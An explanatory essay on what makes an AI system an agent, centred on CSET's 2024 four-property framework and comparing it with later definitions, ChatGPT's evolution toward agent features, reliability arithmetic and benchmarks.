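# What makes an AI system an agent: CSET's 2024 report and later definitions

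## How a chatbot becomes an agent, and why CSET took up the question

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, whereas a chatbot answers a user in conversation and leaves any action to the user. In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) trace the idea of an agent to 1950, when the mathematician Claude Shannon built a metal mouse that found its way through an unfamiliar maze by trial and error. The word now usually means a system built around a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in response to text. People disagree about where the category begins. Toner and her co-authors, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, chose to describe properties that make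 a system more or less "agentic" rather than draw a line.

A user who asks a chatbot how to return a pair of shoes gets instructions to follow: find the receipt, look up the order number, fill in the shop's form and arrange a courier. An agent carries out these steps for the user. In *Google I/O 2024*, his keynote as Google's chief executive, Pichai (2024) asked the audience to imagine the company's Gemini model searching the inbox for the receipt, locating the order number, filling in the return form and scheduling the pickup. He presented this as a use that Google was working towards, and added that such systems should act under the user's supervision.

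### From text to action

A language model cannot return shoes on its own, because it only produces text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that announced the first outside tools for ChatGPT, notes that a model's text can contain useful instructions, but "to actually follow these instructions you need another ...". In an agent, that process is the scaffolding, the software around the model that turns its text into actions and feeds the results back to it.

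If a user types "return the shoes I bought last week", the scaffolding puts this goal in a prompt, along with a written description of each tool and the format for calling it. (For ChatGPT's plugins, developers supplied a short file with a name and a description for the model to read, and a pointer to the technical documentation.) The model's reply may include reasoning about what to do first, followed by a command in the agreed format, such as a search of the mailbox for an order confirmation. The scaffolding picks out the command and runs it. The mail service returns the confirmation, the scaffolding adds its text to the prompt, and the model writes again, now with the order number. Its next command might open the shop's returns page, and the one after that might fill in the form. If the courier has no slot on Tuesday, the scaffolding adds that to the prompt as text too, and the model can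 propose Wednesday.

The cycle repeats until the agent reaches its goal, gets stuck or somebody stops it. Some steps need a person. CSET's *Multimodality, Tool Use, and Autonomous Agents*, an explainer from March 2024, describes two ways an agent can get past a login page. The user can sign in at that point, or the agent can have approval in advance, for instance because it works in a browser where the user is already signed in.

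The same model can therefore be used in a chatbot or an agent. It writes text in both cases, and the difference is whether a person or a program receives it. Toner and colleagues reproduce a diagram, adapted from a 2023 study by Megan Kinniment and others, that shows the agent as the model and the scaffolding together. They point out that this arrangement fits a much older picture from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward. In that picture, an agent acts in an environment and then receives the environment's new state. Some of the definitions that compete with CSET's use this loop as the only test of whether a system is an agent.

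*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026) contrasts chatbots with agents. Hayum, Egan and Withers, who work at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, wrote it for an American government body that was gathering advice on the security of agents. Most of the following comparison comes from their paper.

| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What the user types or pastes in | The user's request, then whatever the agent collects as it works: search results, web pages, the output of code |
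| Memory | The current conversation | Files and notes that can outlast a single run |
| Tools | None | A browser, a code interpreter, an email account, other applications |
| Who carries out the action | The user, after reading the answer | The system |

The last row matters for oversight. A chatbot's user has to read each answer to use it, so a person checks every output. A wrong returns address, for example, does no harm until someone writes it on a parcel. An agent may take many steps before anyone looks. The first row matters for security, because each new source of input gives strangers another way to try to slip instructions to the agent.

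The comparison doesn't separate chatbots from agents cleanly, though, as Hayum and colleagues acknowledge in their footnotes. A chatbot takes in only what people give it, unless it can search the web or run code. It remembers only the current conversation, unless someone has connected it to a memory. They write that either addition "potentially crosses the boundary between chatbots and agents". The two columns describe the ends of a range, and most products people use today lie somewhere in between.

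### ChatGPT from 2022 to 2026

ChatGPT has moved through most of that range without changing its name. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an explainer from the French data protection authority CNIL, describes the first version, from November 2022, as only a generative language model. It had none of the things listed in the right-hand column.

The first step was to give the chatbot tools. On 23 March 2023 OpenAI began giving users on a waiting list a web browser, a code interpreter and a set of plugins from other companies. The browser could fetch pages but was designed not to submit forms, so it could have found the shop's returns policy but not filed the return. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record an uneven rollout after that. Browsing reached paying subscribers as a test feature in May 2023. OpenAI withdrew it on 3 July because it sometimes reproduced the full text of a page on request, then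 restored it in late September and ended the test phase in October. The code interpreter became available to subscribers in July.

In February 2024 OpenAI began a small trial of memory, which let ChatGPT keep details from one conversation for use in later ones. Most paying subscribers had the feature by the end of April. In January 2025 OpenAI added scheduled tasks, so a user could ask ChatGPT on Monday to do something on Friday.

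ChatGPT gained more links to other applications over the summer of 2025. In June, subscribers could connect accounts such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub to "deep research", a feature that writes long reports with citations. The same release added support for the Model Context Protocol, a standard developed by the AI company Anthropic that lets a model call functions in outside software. In August, ChatGPT began using a connected Gmail account or calendar in ordinary conversation without the user having to select it each time.

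Between those two releases, OpenAI launched a product that it called an agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), dated 17 July, announced that ChatGPT now had its own virtual computer, with a browser that could click and type as well as read. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), the accompanying release note, lists filling out forms among its uses, so the step missing from Pichai's shoe return was on sale fourteen months after his keynote. Users could switch on "agent mode" from a menu at any point in a conversation, so a single exchange could move from chat to action and back. OpenAI had trained the system to ask permission before a purchase, to require the user's active attention while it sent an email, and to refuse bank transfers.

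OpenAI described the launch as the first time that users could ask ChatGPT to take actions on the web. Whether it was depends on what counts as an action. In 2023, two years before ChatGPT had an agent mode, plugins already let it send information to outside services and change data there. CSET gave the example of adding items to an Instacart grocery order.

In 2026, OpenAI further reduced what the user had to do. From 25 August, paying subscribers could have ChatGPT work on websites that require a login and stay signed in for the next task, with confirmation required before payments and other consequential steps. On the same day, OpenAI let outside events start tasks, so that ChatGPT could, for example, act on a new email without anyone typing a request at that moment. On 29 September, it introduced "dots", always-on agents within ChatGPT that keep working on a goal between conversations.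 The user decides which applications a dot may use and what it may do without asking.

No single release moved ChatGPT from one column of the table to the other, and three dates for when it became an agent are defensible, depending on the definition. Someone who looks for tools will choose March 2023. Going by the maker's label gives July 2025, although OpenAI had already written in April of that year that its new models could "agentically use and combine" ChatGPT's tools. Someone who expects an agent to keep working while its user is asleep might choose September 2026.

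### The workshop and its report

CSET took up the question when little of this had happened. The immediate cause was a group of open-source projects from 2023, such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI, whose developers built scaffolding around an existing LLM and gave the resulting system a goal instead of a question. A user could ask for a presentation about a new business idea, to be sent to suitable investors, and the program would make a plan and try to carry it out, browsing the web and running code as it went. It usually got stuck. Toner and colleagues judge that these early agents made too many errors to be of practical use, but also that the step from writing text to acting on the world might be much smaller than people had supposed. A small open-source program had achieved part of it without any new kind of model.

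LLMs were not an obvious starting point for agents, since their makers had not designed them to act. Toner and colleagues suggest that LLMs attracted developers because they already had, to some degree, abilities that an agent needs. They contain a good deal of knowledge about the world, follow instructions in ordinary language, and can draft a plan for an open-ended goal. They can also use email, web pages, and other channels that people use at a computer. Earlier agents had mostly succeeded in narrow settings such as board games. LLMs had some competence in almost any setting that text can describe, and developers hoped that competence in writing about a task would extend to doing it.

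That hope attracted investors, and by the spring of 2024 start-ups such as Adept, MultiOn and Lindy had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build agents. In May, the month Pichai gave his shoe example, Microsoft promised tools that would "act as independent agents" with less human intervention, and CSET held its workshop.

The participants came from industry, academia, government and civil society, and their fields ranged from AI development and testing to law and cybersecurity. The report that followed in October names eighteen authors. The first five listed, Helen Toner, John Bansemer, Kyle Crichton, Matt Burtell and Thomas Woodside, organised the workshop, and all were at CSET at the time or shortly before. The other thirteen include four law professors, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, an office director at DARPA (the American military's research agency) and the head of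 policy at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. This mix of fields matters because an engineer may want a definition that describes how a system works, while a lawyer needs to know who answers for what it did, and a single sentence can easily fail to do both.

During the workshop, the organisers asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular branch of the Washington public library, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. In earlier trials, the same agent had once got the book right but the branch wrong, and had once got both right. Three or four attempts are too few to measure reliability precisely, but the report gives a general reason to expect such results: errors accumulate over the steps of a task. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete a twenty-step task only about 36 per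 cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, the figure is 98 per cent. A modest gain in reliability at each step can thus make a useless agent usable, which is one reason it made sense to discuss policy for agents that could not yet reserve a book reliably.

The report concluded that agents were "not particularly useful today" and that wide adoption would need further advances, but this assessment has dated. By March 2026, Hayum and colleagues were describing long autonomous runs as increasingly common, and they thought security, more than capability, was now holding agents back.

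Toner and colleagues observe that there is no consensus on when a system counts as an agent. They recommend thinking instead of "a cluster of properties that can be present to greater or lesser degrees": the complexity of the goal, the complexity of the environment, independent planning and adaptation, and direct action. Together these determine how agentic a system is, and in what ways. Toner and colleagues want only to identify a loose family of systems that companies were building. They leave aside the long philosophical debate about agency, in which many writers look for a clear boundary between agents and other systems, often the capacity to represent the world.

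The report does not argue at length for this choice, but ChatGPT's later history gives it reasonable support. Any single line would have separated two releases of the same product, a few months apart, that had more in common with each other than with the rest of their class. The drawback is that someone who asks whether a given system is an agent will not get a yes or a no.

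## The four properties in the CSET report

In place of a yes or a no, Toner and colleagues give each system a position on four scales.

Goal complexity is low for a system that carries out single, explicitly defined tasks and high for one that pursues complex, longer-term goals or a variety of goals. Looking up one order number is near the low end, while "Deal with everything this household needs to return" is much higher because it has no natural end and contains many smaller jobs. The definition combines difficulty, duration and variety, which do not always increase together.

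Environment complexity depends on the settings in which a system can operate effectively. A setting is more complex if it has more possible states and actions and is harder to predict. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but the rules fix what each move does to the board. The web is less predictable, since a shop can redesign its returns page at any time.

Systems at the low end of independent planning and adaptation follow steps that someone wrote in advance. At the high end, a system makes its own plan for reaching the goal and changes it when circumstances change, as the shoe-returning agent does when it proposes Wednesday because the courier has no slot on Tuesday. Planning and adapting are separate abilities, though. A program can plan a good delivery route in the morning but fail to change it when a road floods.

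Direct action is low if a system only gives information or recommendations for a person to act on, and high if it acts on its environment itself. The environment can be real or virtual, and the system doesn't need a robot body. In Toner and colleagues' example, a bot that manages a shop's stock could work entirely online and still hire people through a job platform or have goods delivered to an address.

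### Autonomy, long horizons and tools

Everyday talk about agents relies on three other terms, autonomy, long-horizon planning and tool use, and each of them cuts across the list.

Autonomy, the extent to which a system acts without a person directing or approving each step, involves both independent planning and direct action. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) avoided relying on the term because they found that it combines things they wanted to keep separate. Their example is factory robots, many of which are highly autonomous because they run for long periods without an operator. But these robots work only inside the factory and affect only the product in front of them, so Chan and colleagues conclude that they "do not have agency". On CSET's scales, such a robot would probably rate high on direct action and low on the other three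 properties.

An agent that needs approval before it acts is harder to classify. Suppose an agent fills in an order and waits for the user's approval before paying. It still makes the payment itself, so it seems to fit CSET's wording of direct action. The corresponding property in Chan and colleagues' list covers only effects without a human in the loop, so the same agent would rate lower on that property. The difference affects real products such as ChatGPT's agent mode, which asks permission before a purchase.

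In CSET's scheme, a long time horizon makes a goal more complex, while working out the steps toward it counts as planning. Chan and colleagues had earlier treated long-term planning as a separate category. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023, lists long time horizons and the use of several external tools as features of the environment.

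Different tools add to different properties. The browser that ChatGPT gained in March 2023 could read pages but not submit forms, so it gave the system a larger environment but little more ability to act directly. An email account with permission to send adds both. Shavit and colleagues also say that browsing helps a model adapt and that running code helps it work independently.

### Three ladders

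Toner and colleagues illustrate the scales with nine systems, arranged in three groups that are each ordered from less to more agentic. Some of the systems existed in 2024 and others were hypothetical.

The ladder for games starts with a chess engine such as Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The next rungs are a system that plays several Atari games and one that plays StarCraft II, a complex strategy video game. The systems differ mainly in their goals and environments. Deep Blue also rates lower on independent planning because its designers gave it a database of openings and endgames, so it had less to work out during play. Game-playing systems generally get a moderate rating for direct action because they play without human help, but in an environment with no connection to the real world.

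That moderate rating is hard to reconcile with a definition that accepts virtual environments. Toner and colleagues seem to be judging how much an action can change in the wider world, as well as who carries it out. Ranking the Atari player's goals as more complex than those in chess is also open to question. Beating Kasparov is far harder for a human than clearing the screen in Breakout, so the ranking holds only if variety counts for more than difficulty.

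The lowest system in the ladder for cyber offence is a chatbot that advises a human hacker. It rates low on direct action because nothing happens unless the user acts on the advice. The middle system wins a "Capture the Flag" competition, a staged hacking contest, on its own. It rates lower on goals, environment and direct action than it would against a real target, because a contest is simpler and more constrained. The top system plans and carries out a real intrusion after one high-level instruction and rates highly on all four properties.

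The corporate ladder begins with a personal assistant that orders food, books flights or finds a time for a meeting. Toner and colleagues call it moderately agentic, rating it relatively high on direct action but only moderate on goals and planning. Its environment rating is lower if it works through a few structured channels, such as a dedicated service for sending invitations, and higher if it can freely use the user's browser. The same model can therefore get different ratings in two products.

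A system that managed a factory would rate higher on goals, environment and planning, because it would set production schedules, manage stock and improve workflows. The "CEO-AI" would rate higher still. It would run an entire business, from choosing its objectives to negotiating with suppliers. Toner and colleagues liken it to a test that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed in 2023. To pass, a system would have to earn $1 million by itself on a retail web platform from an initial investment of $100,000.

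### Where the list came from

An endnote credits the list to three earlier works, whose authors overlap with CSET's. Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote the OpenAI paper, and Iason Gabriel, who contributed to another of the sources, also co-wrote the CSET report. The report's acknowledgements thank Alan Chan. Agreement among the lists is therefore weaker evidence of a wide consensus than agreement among unconnected authors would be.

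Chan and colleagues were writing about harm, and wanted to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They drew on principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party delegates a task to another with different information and incentives. They used the example of a literature review. A person using a search engine has to type the queries, read the papers and write the notes. A more agentic system would take only the topic and do the rest, and the user would not need to say, or be able to say, which papers were relevant.

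OpenAI's paper, by Shavit and colleagues, put more weight on ability. It describes a system as more agentic the better it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments" with little direct human supervision. Toner and colleagues do not say which property came from which source, but the wording suggests the following matches.

| CSET's property | Closest match in Chan and colleagues | Closest match in Shavit and colleagues |
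|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | Long-term planning, in part | Goal complexity: how hard the goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve |
| Environment complexity | None | Environmental complexity |
| Independent planning and adaptation | Underspecification: reaching a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it | Adaptability: reacting well to new or unexpected circumstances |
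| Direct action | Directness of impact: affecting the world without a human in between | Independent execution, in part: reliably reaching goals with little human intervention or supervision |
| None | Goal-directedness: having a particular quantifiable objective by design or training | None |

CSET took two of its headings almost unchanged from OpenAI and combined underspecification with adaptability. It dropped goal-directedness, perhaps because the idea fits language models poorly. The designers of a chess engine build in the goal of winning, whereas an LLM agent gets its goal from a prompt after training. Chan and colleagues' original four characteristics remained in use after CSET's report, and *The AI Agent Index* (2025) traced the new risks of agents to them.

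The third source influenced the CSET report less. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Keeling, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) looked for a working definition of "AI assistant". They observed that people might picture an assistant as an independent agent that performs delegated tasks, or as an extension of the user's own mind that retrieves information and draws inferences. The two ends of CSET's scale for direct action roughly match these pictures.

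None of these lists depends on whether a system really has intentions. Toner and colleagues cite philosophers who worked on that question, but then set their work aside. In 1957, Elizabeth Anscombe identified intentional actions as those for which it makes sense to ask the agent why. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person's reason for acting, a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, also causes the action. Fred Dretske held that a system acts for reasons when what its internal states represent helps explain its behaviour. Daniel Dennett, whom Toner and colleagues also cite, held that anything counts as an agent if attributing beliefs and desires to it is a good way to predict its behaviour. His view fits poorly into the debate they describe about where to draw the line, because a system can meet his test to a greater or lesser degree.

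There is a practical reason not to define agents by their capacity to represent the world. Toner and colleagues note that experts dispute whether words such as "knowledge" and "understanding" apply to LLMs at all. A definition based on that capacity would have to wait until the dispute ended, while companies continued to sell systems that make purchases. Still, the four properties do not avoid the question entirely, because goal complexity presupposes that a system has a goal. In a footnote, Shavit and colleagues assume that an agentic system can be modeled as having goals, and they allow a goal as minimal as following the instructions it receives.

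### Comparing two systems

The report gives no units for the scales and no weights for combining them, so one system is clearly more agentic than another only if it is at least as high on every property and higher on at least one. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of systems can't be ranked.

The StarCraft player and the personal assistant can't be ranked on the four properties alone, because each is ahead on one of them. The StarCraft player is high on independent planning and moderate on direct action, while the assistant is moderate on planning and relatively high on direct action. This rules out a ranking whatever their goals and environments are like. Ranking them would require deciding how much weight to give planning relative to direct action, and the CSET report gives no rule for this. Its ladders mostly avoid the problem because each covers one kind of work, with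 examples that tend to rise on several properties together.

Someone worried about an AI system making unsupervised purchases can look at direct action alone. An overall rank would hide that property. But a rule for "highly agentic" systems would be harder to apply, because two officials could weigh the properties differently and both follow the text.

### Reliability

Another difficulty is that environment complexity covers the settings in which a system can operate "effectively", so a system that has free use of the web but keeps failing there does not get a high rating. The agent that failed the library test at CSET's workshop had all the access it needed. Its mistakes lower its rating without reducing what it was able to do. By the same logic, a clumsy agent with a credit card is less agentic than a competent one, even though it poses a greater risk to its owner.

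Shavit and colleagues face the same tension. They write that agenticness is conceptually distinct from performance on a given task, but they define independent execution by how "reliably" a system can achieve its goals. They partly address this by saying that better performance may "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent.

This unlocking can be abrupt because the probability of success at each step compounds over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the agent cannot repair a mistake, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. The earlier figure of 36 per cent is 0.95²⁰. Toner and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in an April 2024 interview that a mistake somewhere becomes very likely unless each step is about 99.9 per cent accurate.

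| Success at each step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | about 693 steps |

A user watching single steps would hardly notice if an agent's success rate per step rose from 95 to 99.9 per cent. But that increase cuts the error rate by a factor of fifty, and the tasks the agent can finish half the time become about fifty times as long.

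Real agents violate both assumptions. Many can see the result of a step and try again. An agent that gets 95 per cent of steps right at first and repairs half of its mistakes would finish a twenty-step task about 60 per cent of the time. Repairing nine in ten would raise that to about 90 per cent. Failures also cluster. An agent that misunderstands one request in twenty, gets every step of that task wrong and makes no other errors would average 95 per cent per step and still complete 95 per cent of its tasks. The formula is more useful for explaining why long tasks are hard than for predicting how often a particular product will fail.

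METR, the testing organisation, measures something close to the last column of the table, but uses human working time instead of steps. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a horizon on software tasks of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

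Office work and errands are closer to the library test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives a score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7 per cent and took roughly 75 minutes. If such a task took a hundred steps, and the score were the share of tasks completed, the formula would imply about 99.7 per cent success at each step. The errands OpenAI lists for the model include an appointment at the DMV, the American office for driving licences, a task much like reserving a book.

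OpenAI's *LifeVal*, a benchmark from November 2026, covers everyday tasks such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork. A summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), reports that GPT-5.2 averaged 49.3 per cent across the benchmark's 169 tasks and GPT-6 Astra averaged 80.6 per cent. GPT-5.6 had already reached 80.0 per cent, so almost all of the gain came before Astra. The summary adds that OpenAI's announcement omits the full list of tasks and the grading method, so outsiders cannot reproduce the scores.

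The standard is higher for paid work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. An agent's position on the environment scale therefore depends partly on who sets the standard. The criteria for effectiveness also vary with the task. A library reservation is right or wrong, but many different plans for a trip could satisfy the traveller. *EverydayBench* (2026), a set of 77 everyday tasks, therefore fixes the criteria for success before the agent starts but leaves the outcome open.

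### OpenAI's Dots on the four properties

CSET has not rated Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2026. The ratings below are the author's, on a rough scale of low, moderate and high.

Dots rate high on direct action. They can browse the web, send emails and make purchases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*), depending on the accounts and services the user opens to them. A dot that could only read its user's calendar would rate much lower, because it could do little except advise.

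Environment complexity is moderate to high. Each dot has its own cloud computer, according to *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (TechSpot, 2026). *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) lists emails, logins and calendar events among the things it can reach. *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) adds the workplace messaging services Slack and Microsoft Teams, where a colleague can change the situation at any moment. This setting is far more open than any game. The rating is not plainly high because of reliability, as the model behind Dots at their launch missed about a fifth of the available marks on OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks.

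The dot rates high on independent planning and adaptation, though there is less evidence for this rating. The user sets a goal, and the dot works out the steps, keeps working between conversations and can act without a new request. A list of features shows less clearly how well it recovers when a plan fails.

Goal complexity is moderate. Forlini writes that OpenAI measures this kind of work on tasks such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. These goals are varied and can extend beyond a single conversation, but they are much simpler than running a factory.

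On these ratings, a dot is more agentic than CSET's personal assistant of 2024, since it rates at least as high on every property and higher on planning. It is less agentic than the CEO-AI. The StarCraft player is still hard to rank against a dot, which has more varied but easier goals. A dot's own position can also change from one errand to the next, because in November 2026 OpenAI began routing its tasks to different models. Some are cheaper to run than the company's best, and they may not all be equally reliable.

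## Other ways to separate agents from chatbots

Nearly two years after the CSET report, agents still had no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) illustrates this with the wording of two leading companies. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which tells a customer what to expect. Anthropic describes how the software runs, with the language model directing its own process and tool use. A fixed script that files expense claims every Friday arguably fits OpenAI's wording but not Anthropic's, while a model that directs its own search for an hour and finds nothing fits only Anthropic's.

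The main alternatives to CSET's four scales are an old textbook definition, a test of how the software works, profiles across several dimensions, and levels of autonomy.

### The textbook definition

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a leading textbook since 1995, defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A robot does this with cameras and motors, and a program that returns shoes online does it by reading and clicking on web pages. The definition is useful because it covers both without requiring consciousness, language or intentions, so researchers can apply it to any system, including ones nobody had thought of in 1995.

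The textbook definition also covers too much. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Agents That Matter* that a thermostat qualifies, since it senses the temperature and switches the heating on. An ordinary chatbot also qualifies if the conversation counts as its environment. In 1997 Stan Franklin and Art Graesser proposed a narrower definition, in which an autonomous agent follows "its own agenda" over time and its actions affect what it senses later. A thermostat still meets most of this, because the heating it switches on changes its next reading. Only the phrase "its own agenda" might exclude it, and that phrase brings back the question about real goals that the textbook definition avoids.

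Kapoor and colleagues, writing three months before CSET's report appeared, also preferred a spectrum to a dividing line. They did not offer a new definition. Instead they collected the factors that lead people to call a system more agentic, and found three clusters:

- **Environment and goals.** The system works in a more complex environment, with more kinds of task, longer time horizons or unexpected changes, and pursues complex goals without instructions on how to reach them.
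- **User interface and supervision.** People can instruct the system in ordinary language, and it acts for them with less supervision.
- **System design.** The system uses tools or planning techniques, and the language model decides what the program does next.

The first two clusters overlap heavily with CSET's list. The third differs because it concerns how developers build a system, whereas CSET's properties concern what the system does. This distinction matters because a more agentic design doesn't guarantee that a system can do more, as Kapoor and colleagues' own experiments show. On 164 programming problems, they compared elaborate agents, which debugged their code or reflected on their mistakes, with a simple method. If the model's code failed the example tests, this method ran the model again, up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time. It was about as accurate as the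 best of the elaborate agents, one of which cost over fifty times as much.

### A model in a loop with tools

Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that system design alone separates agents from chatbots. They say an agent differs from a chatbot in kind because its developer has put the model inside a loop, in which the scaffolding runs the model's commands and feeds back the results. They call it a fallacy to treat autonomy as a level on a scale, since reducing human supervision of a chatbot will never produce this loop, which a developer has to write.

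Their best argument is that a more powerful model does not necessarily make a system more agentic. On their account, the most advanced model in the world has no agency if it only produces text, while an older, smaller model is highly agentic if it runs in a loop and can write to a live database. The test is also practical, because an inspector could look for the loop in the code without having to judge how complex a goal is.

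But a loop that can only search the web passes this test, and so does one that can spend the user's money. The user will care much more about that difference than about the loop. Permissions also vary by degree, since a system may be able to read emails, draft them, send them to colleagues or send them to anyone. Osmond and Jego want regulators to examine these permissions, so the objection doesn't affect their practical advice. It does weaken their claim that treating agency as a matter of degree is a mistake. They call some systems "highly agentic" themselves, and their proposed definition includes "minimal human intervention", which is also a matter of degree.

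The confirmation step causes a similar difficulty. Osmond and Jego describe autonomy as executing a function from the model's text without a human confirming it first. ChatGPT's agent mode runs in a loop but asks before a purchase, so by this description it is autonomous while it compares prices but not when it pays. The loop is best seen as a minimum requirement for an agent. Without it, or something like it, the model can only produce text, but a system that has it may still be able to do very little.

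Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes a slightly different distinction, based on who decides the next step. In a workflow, developers set the sequence of steps in code and the model carries out parts of it, whereas in an agent the model chooses the steps. A workflow for returning shoes would always search the mailbox, extract the order number, fill in the form and book the courier. If the courier had no slot on Tuesday, the workflow would stop unless a programmer had foreseen the problem, but an agent could try Wednesday or a different courier.

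Anthropic calls both kinds "agentic systems" and advises developers to use the simplest one that works. The distinction between them isn't always clear. In one of the listed workflows, a central model breaks up a task, hands the pieces to other models and combines their answers. Anthropic notes that the central model chooses these pieces to suit the task, so they aren't defined in advance. The code fixes the overall pattern, but the model determines much of what happens within it, so this workflow has some of what is supposed to distinguish an agent.

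### Profiles

If several features matter and each comes in degrees, one option is to report all of them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science and chooses four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Unlike CSET, it gives each property numbered grades from 0 to 5.

The grades for autonomy adapt the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. At 0, the system can do only what its principal (the person or organization it works for) dictates. At 3, it does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions, and at 5 it works without oversight or control. Goal complexity starts with a system that pursues a single goal directly. It reaches 3 when the system can break a goal into subgoals, 4 when it has to balance and sequence many of them, and 5 when it can generate its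 own goals. Generality starts with one task, such as a single game, and rises to a family of related tasks at 2, several different domains at 3, and eventually everything human minds can do.

Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. "Mediated" here means the system affects the real world only through people, as a chatbot does when someone follows its advice.

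| Impact on the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

On this scheme, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gets 3 for autonomy, 3 for efficacy and 4 for goal complexity when it has tools such as a browser. Each grade is one higher than that of ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools. The agent and the chatbot both get 3 for generality.

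CSET's list has a weakness in that it counts the variety of a system's goals as part of their complexity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel fix this by rating generality separately, so they can give AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, the lowest grade above zero for generality without implying that Go is simple. CSET's moderate ratings for game-playing systems also seemed to assume that an action counts for less if it changes nothing outside the game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make that judgement explicit by rating efficacy separately.

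Grading these properties separately can also guide separate rules for each. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect autonomy with how much supervision a system needs, efficacy with how risky it is, goal complexity with how hard its work is to check, and generality with whether rules should cover one sector or all of them.

The efficacy grid does not easily fit the systems that prompted most of this debate. An agent that buys shoes online acts directly on a real digital environment, without a human intermediary or any handling of physical objects, and the grid has no column for that kind of environment. A thermostat has a constrained effect on a physical environment and would get a 3, the same as Claude with a browser. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the grid as initial guidance and expect the weights to need adjustment.

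Measurement is the larger obstacle, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign the grades by judgement. They suggest some possible measures, such as how long a human would need for the tasks a system can complete. Lassiter and Bent have gathered many more and sorted them under five dimensions of their own. One of these, temporal coherence, is the ability to stay consistent across memory, context and intent. Neither CSET nor Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list it separately.

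Many of these measures test skill. The Tool Dexterity Index, for example, gives a system 1 point for the best use of a tool, subtracts 1 for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. A system that had ten opportunities, made the best use of a tool in seven, misused a tool in one and ignored a better tool in two would score 0.5. A system whose only tool is a calculator could score 1.

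### Levels of autonomy

A single scale is easier to write into a rule than a profile is. The idea is much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. The levels for self-driving cars show that regulators and industry can use such a scale, but researchers disagree about what one for AI agents should measure.

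*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades systems by how much of the program the model controls. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades them by what is left for the user to do. Both scales have five levels, but a system can be at a different level on each.

| Step | What the model controls (Mitchell and colleagues) | The user's role (Feng and colleagues) |
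|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing in the program's flow | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Which path the program takes | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work |
| 3 | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | Consultant: gives preferences and feedback |
| 4 | What to do next and whether to continue | Approver: removes obstacles and signs off consequential actions |
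| 5 | The writing and running of new code | Observer: watches, with only an emergency off-switch |

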